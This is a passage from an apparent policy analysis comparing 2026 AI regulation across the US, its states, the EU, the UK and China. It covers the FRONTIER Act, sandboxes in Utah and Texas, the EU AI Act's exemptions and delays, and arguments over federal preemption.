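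Preemption would also protect anyone who builds an AI model, including companies below the 10²⁶ threshold for the federal duties, so neither level of government could demand catastrophic-risk disclosures from a smaller developer under these laws. The summary says officials could raise the threshold but does not mention lowering it. The disclosure requirements would therefore not cover a dangerous model that needed less computation.

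The licensed organizations would have to judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one outweighed by the model's expected benefits. The EPA had to make a similar comparison under the old chemicals law, and lost in court over how it did so. The benefits of a general-purpose AI model would be harder to estimate than those of asbestos pipe.

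The bill also limits the liability of assessors, but not of developers. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the assessors only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that willful misconduct caused it. Supporters can argue that few firms would take on this work if one disaster could bankrupt them. But the limit also protects assessors who were merely careless, and lawsuits are one of the few ways the public could learn that an assessment was poor.

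ARI responded in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). As of September, the bill was still in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

### The Senate draft

Senators were discussing a stricter draft bill, which *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes in a summary of a Reuters report. The draft would override state AI laws, but it would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court.

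The negotiators had not published any text, so the scope of the preemption, the evidence a developer would have to provide and any end date were unknown. They disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The talks had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz told them any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections.

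Democrats won both chambers in those elections. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) pointed out that a new bill would still have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

### Voluntary tests and two withdrawn models

In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. As written, it is a pro-innovation provision, with no compulsory testing and no stated penalty for companies that decline.

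On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

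The written rules therefore understated the government's power. A company that read only the executive order would have concluded that it could decline a test and release its model. California's DMV also stopped a company's product quickly when it suspended Cruise, but it acted under published permit conditions and gave its reasons. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework worked, so the public cannot tell what the government tests for or whether it has found anything.

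This arrangement is unsatisfactory for both sides of the safety debate. Companies cannot predict which models the government will stop, and the public has no assurance that it will stop the dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this discretion with a written procedure. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The company could ask for a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of such a risk.

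Even so, a company in Anthropic's position might not get relief much sooner. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide after the company requested a hearing, and courts generally could not review the order until it became final. A 19-day suspension could end before anyone ruled on it. The government could still rely on export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping a model away from a foreign military.

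### Sandboxes in Utah and Texas

In 2024, Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can agree to reduce penalties or give a company time to correct violations while it tests an AI product. The 2024 law allowed agreements of up to a year, with one extension of the same length, and let the state limit the number of users. One of the earliest agreements gave ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health app for teenagers, time to fix any violation before the state imposed a penalty.

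In January 2026, Utah began a trial that let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The program excluded drugs with a high potential for abuse. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could work alone.

That review can catch common mistakes, but if the system makes a dangerous error in one renewal out of every thousand, there is about a 78 percent chance that none appears among 250 renewals (0.999^250). The company also gave the state a comparison in which its AI agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases, but urgent care is a different task from spotting a patient whose long-standing prescription has become unsafe. Patients who run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment also suffer harm, and a successful trial could help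 them.

Utah's AI office has clearly contributed to one law, which the legislature passed in 2025 after the office studied mental health chatbots. The law restricts how the chatbots' makers use personal data and requires them to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Companies that keep and follow a written safety policy gain a legal defense. The study probably contributed more to the law than any waiver did, since Utah could have consulted developers and therapists without relaxing a rule.

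Texas's AI law, passed in 2025, took effect in January 2026. It lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without some state licenses or approvals, and the attorney general cannot bring charges over a rule the state has waived. The waivers do not cover the law's own bans, including its ban on building AI to encourage suicide or violence. Companies in the testing program must report to the state every three months on performance, risks and consumer feedback. It is too early to tell whether these reports will reveal harm.

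Neither state can waive federal law. A Texas company must still get any FDA approval its medical device requires, much as Arizona's fintech firms still needed licenses in other states.

### The European Union's exemptions and delays

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps the police. Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Act bans a few uses outright and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

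The law also exempts AI systems built solely for scientific research, as well as most testing before a product goes on sale. Free and open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk, fall under a ban or have to carry a transparency notice. Developers of open-source general-purpose models can skip some documentation but must still publish a summary of their training data.

The EU AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The exemption is therefore fairly narrow for the most dangerous models, provided that training computation is a good sign of danger.

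The Act also requires each EU country to provide an AI sandbox. Companies in the sandbox must still follow the rules, unlike under Cruz's bill. Each company agrees on a testing plan with a national regulator, which gives guidance and can stop the trial if serious risks appear. A company that follows the plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but must still compensate anyone it injures. The regulator writes an exit report, which the public can see only if the company and the regulator both agree.

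The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late. The EU's governments and parliament reached a deal in May 2026.

| Requirement | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
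| Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| A sandbox in each country | August 2026 | August 2027 |

Companies had a fair complaint, because preparing for a rule without its standards can waste money and still leave them in breach. But the delay also lets more systems avoid the requirements, because the Act grandfathers most high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements take effect, until their makers significantly change the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but it can now stay on sale without meeting the requirements for as long as its design stays much the same.

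Other European laws, including those on data protection and discrimination, still restrain these companies. A new product liability directive, which EU countries must apply from December 9, 2026, also covers software. It lets people claim for injuries and property damage, so it would not help someone whom a faulty program rejected for a job. The Commission proposed a separate law to make AI lawsuits easier but withdrew it in 2025.

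### Britain's principles without a statute

In its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government chose not to legislate at first, arguing that rigid new legislation could hold back innovation. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability. The principles had no legal force, but the government expected to require regulators to take them into account later if experience showed this was necessary.

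The UK's 2023 white paper "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" set up no system for companies to prove anything in return for lighter regulation. Regulators would watch for harm in their own fields, while a central team in government looked for gaps. This could work for a medical device or a loan, which already had a regulator, but nobody was responsible for a general-purpose model that could be used for either. In 2024 the government acknowledged that the most powerful systems would eventually need binding rules. It had already founded the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests models with their developers' cooperation.

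The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but by early 2026 it had not published a bill. Its focus had moved to growth, and in October 2025 it proposed an AI Growth Lab, a set of sandboxes in which ministers or regulators could temporarily relax existing rules in areas such as health care and housing. They would not be able to relax some protections, including those for consumer safety and workers' rights.

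### The provisions compared

| Provision | Form | Protection relaxed | Required in return | Who records harm | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Regulatory sandbox | Federal agency rules | Risk plan and regular reports | The company, then OSTP | 12 years; waivers up to 10 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Preemption | State laws on AI development | Safety frameworks and audits | Developers, auditors and the Commerce Department | 3 years |
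| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Preemption; liability shield for assessors | State laws on catastrophic risk | Reports, audits and outside assessment | Developers, assessors and the Commerce Department | None |
| Senate draft | Preemption | State AI laws | Duty of care | Unknown | Unknown |
| US voluntary testing | Policy clause | Compulsory testing before release | Access to models, if the company agrees | The government, unpublished | None stated |
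| Utah | Regulatory sandbox | Penalties under state rules | Terms set in each agreement | The company and the state | 1 year, renewable once |
| Texas | Regulatory sandbox | State licenses and approvals | Quarterly reports | The company and the state | 36 months, with possible extension |
| EU sandboxes | Regulatory sandbox | Fines under the AI Act | An agreed testing plan | National regulators | Set for each trial |
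| EU research and open-source exemptions | Exemption | Most duties under the AI Act | Little, apart from an open license for open-source products | Mostly nobody under the Act | None |
| EU delay | Exemption, with grandfathering | High-risk duties | Nothing | Regulators under other laws | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UK white paper | Policy clause | New AI legislation | Nothing from companies | Existing regulators | None |

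### One national rule

The sponsors of the House bills argue that people need the same protection everywhere. Obernolte and Trahan wrote that "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines", and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that they want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A model trained in California is available in every state, and a federal agency can use classified weapons information that no state has.

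The argument about start-ups is weaker for laws on the most advanced models than for laws like Colorado's original one, which covered ordinary businesses that used AI to make decisions. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to keep up with three state laws.

States have also developed many of the provisions that a national rule would draw on. DLA Piper found that the June draft borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws, and that Illinois was the closest model for its audits. If Congress had imposed the ten-year ban in 2025, it would have had fewer examples to copy in 2026. Preemption makes more sense after Congress has passed an effective federal rule than as a substitute for one.

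### Competition with China

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework* presents Cruz's plan as a way for America to win the AI race against China. The strongest version of this argument is that even a short delay can matter when rivals are close, and that a dangerous technology would be worse in the hands of an authoritarian government with no interest in restraint.

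Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to register their algorithms and, in many cases, pass a security assessment. China's experience shows that a country can require checks before release and still compete. But the rules mainly control political content, so they aren't evidence that Chinese developers spend as much on preventing catastrophes as American ones would.

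The strength of the competition argument depends on the rule. Publishing a safety framework takes a small share of a leading developer's staff and need not delay a model, so competition gives little reason to override California's law. A power to block a release could delay it by weeks, so the argument is more relevant to the Senate draft. By the same reasoning, it would apply to the export controls that the Trump administration used against Anthropic.

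### Learning before legislating

Supporters of sandboxes believe governments should see how people use AI before writing permanent rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* objects to "outdated or inflexible federal rules" that hold companies back. Some rules do assume a human will do a job. For example, a safety rule that requires a driver to press a brake pedal makes little sense for a driverless car, and a trial could show what should replace it.

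Public Citizen's reply argues mainly that there is little evidence that financial sandboxes have benefited the public, which is a reason to doubt supporters' promises. Companies would choose whether to apply, as they did in those sandboxes, and which rules to challenge. Regulators would therefore learn most about the rules that companies find expensive, and little about dangers that no existing rule covers.

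What governments learn also depends on what they record and who can read it. Cruz's bill is better on disclosure than its critics acknowledge, because OSTP would have to give Congress the application materials along with its annual report on harms. Europe's exit reports can stay private, and the US federal government has published almost nothing about its tests of the most advanced models.
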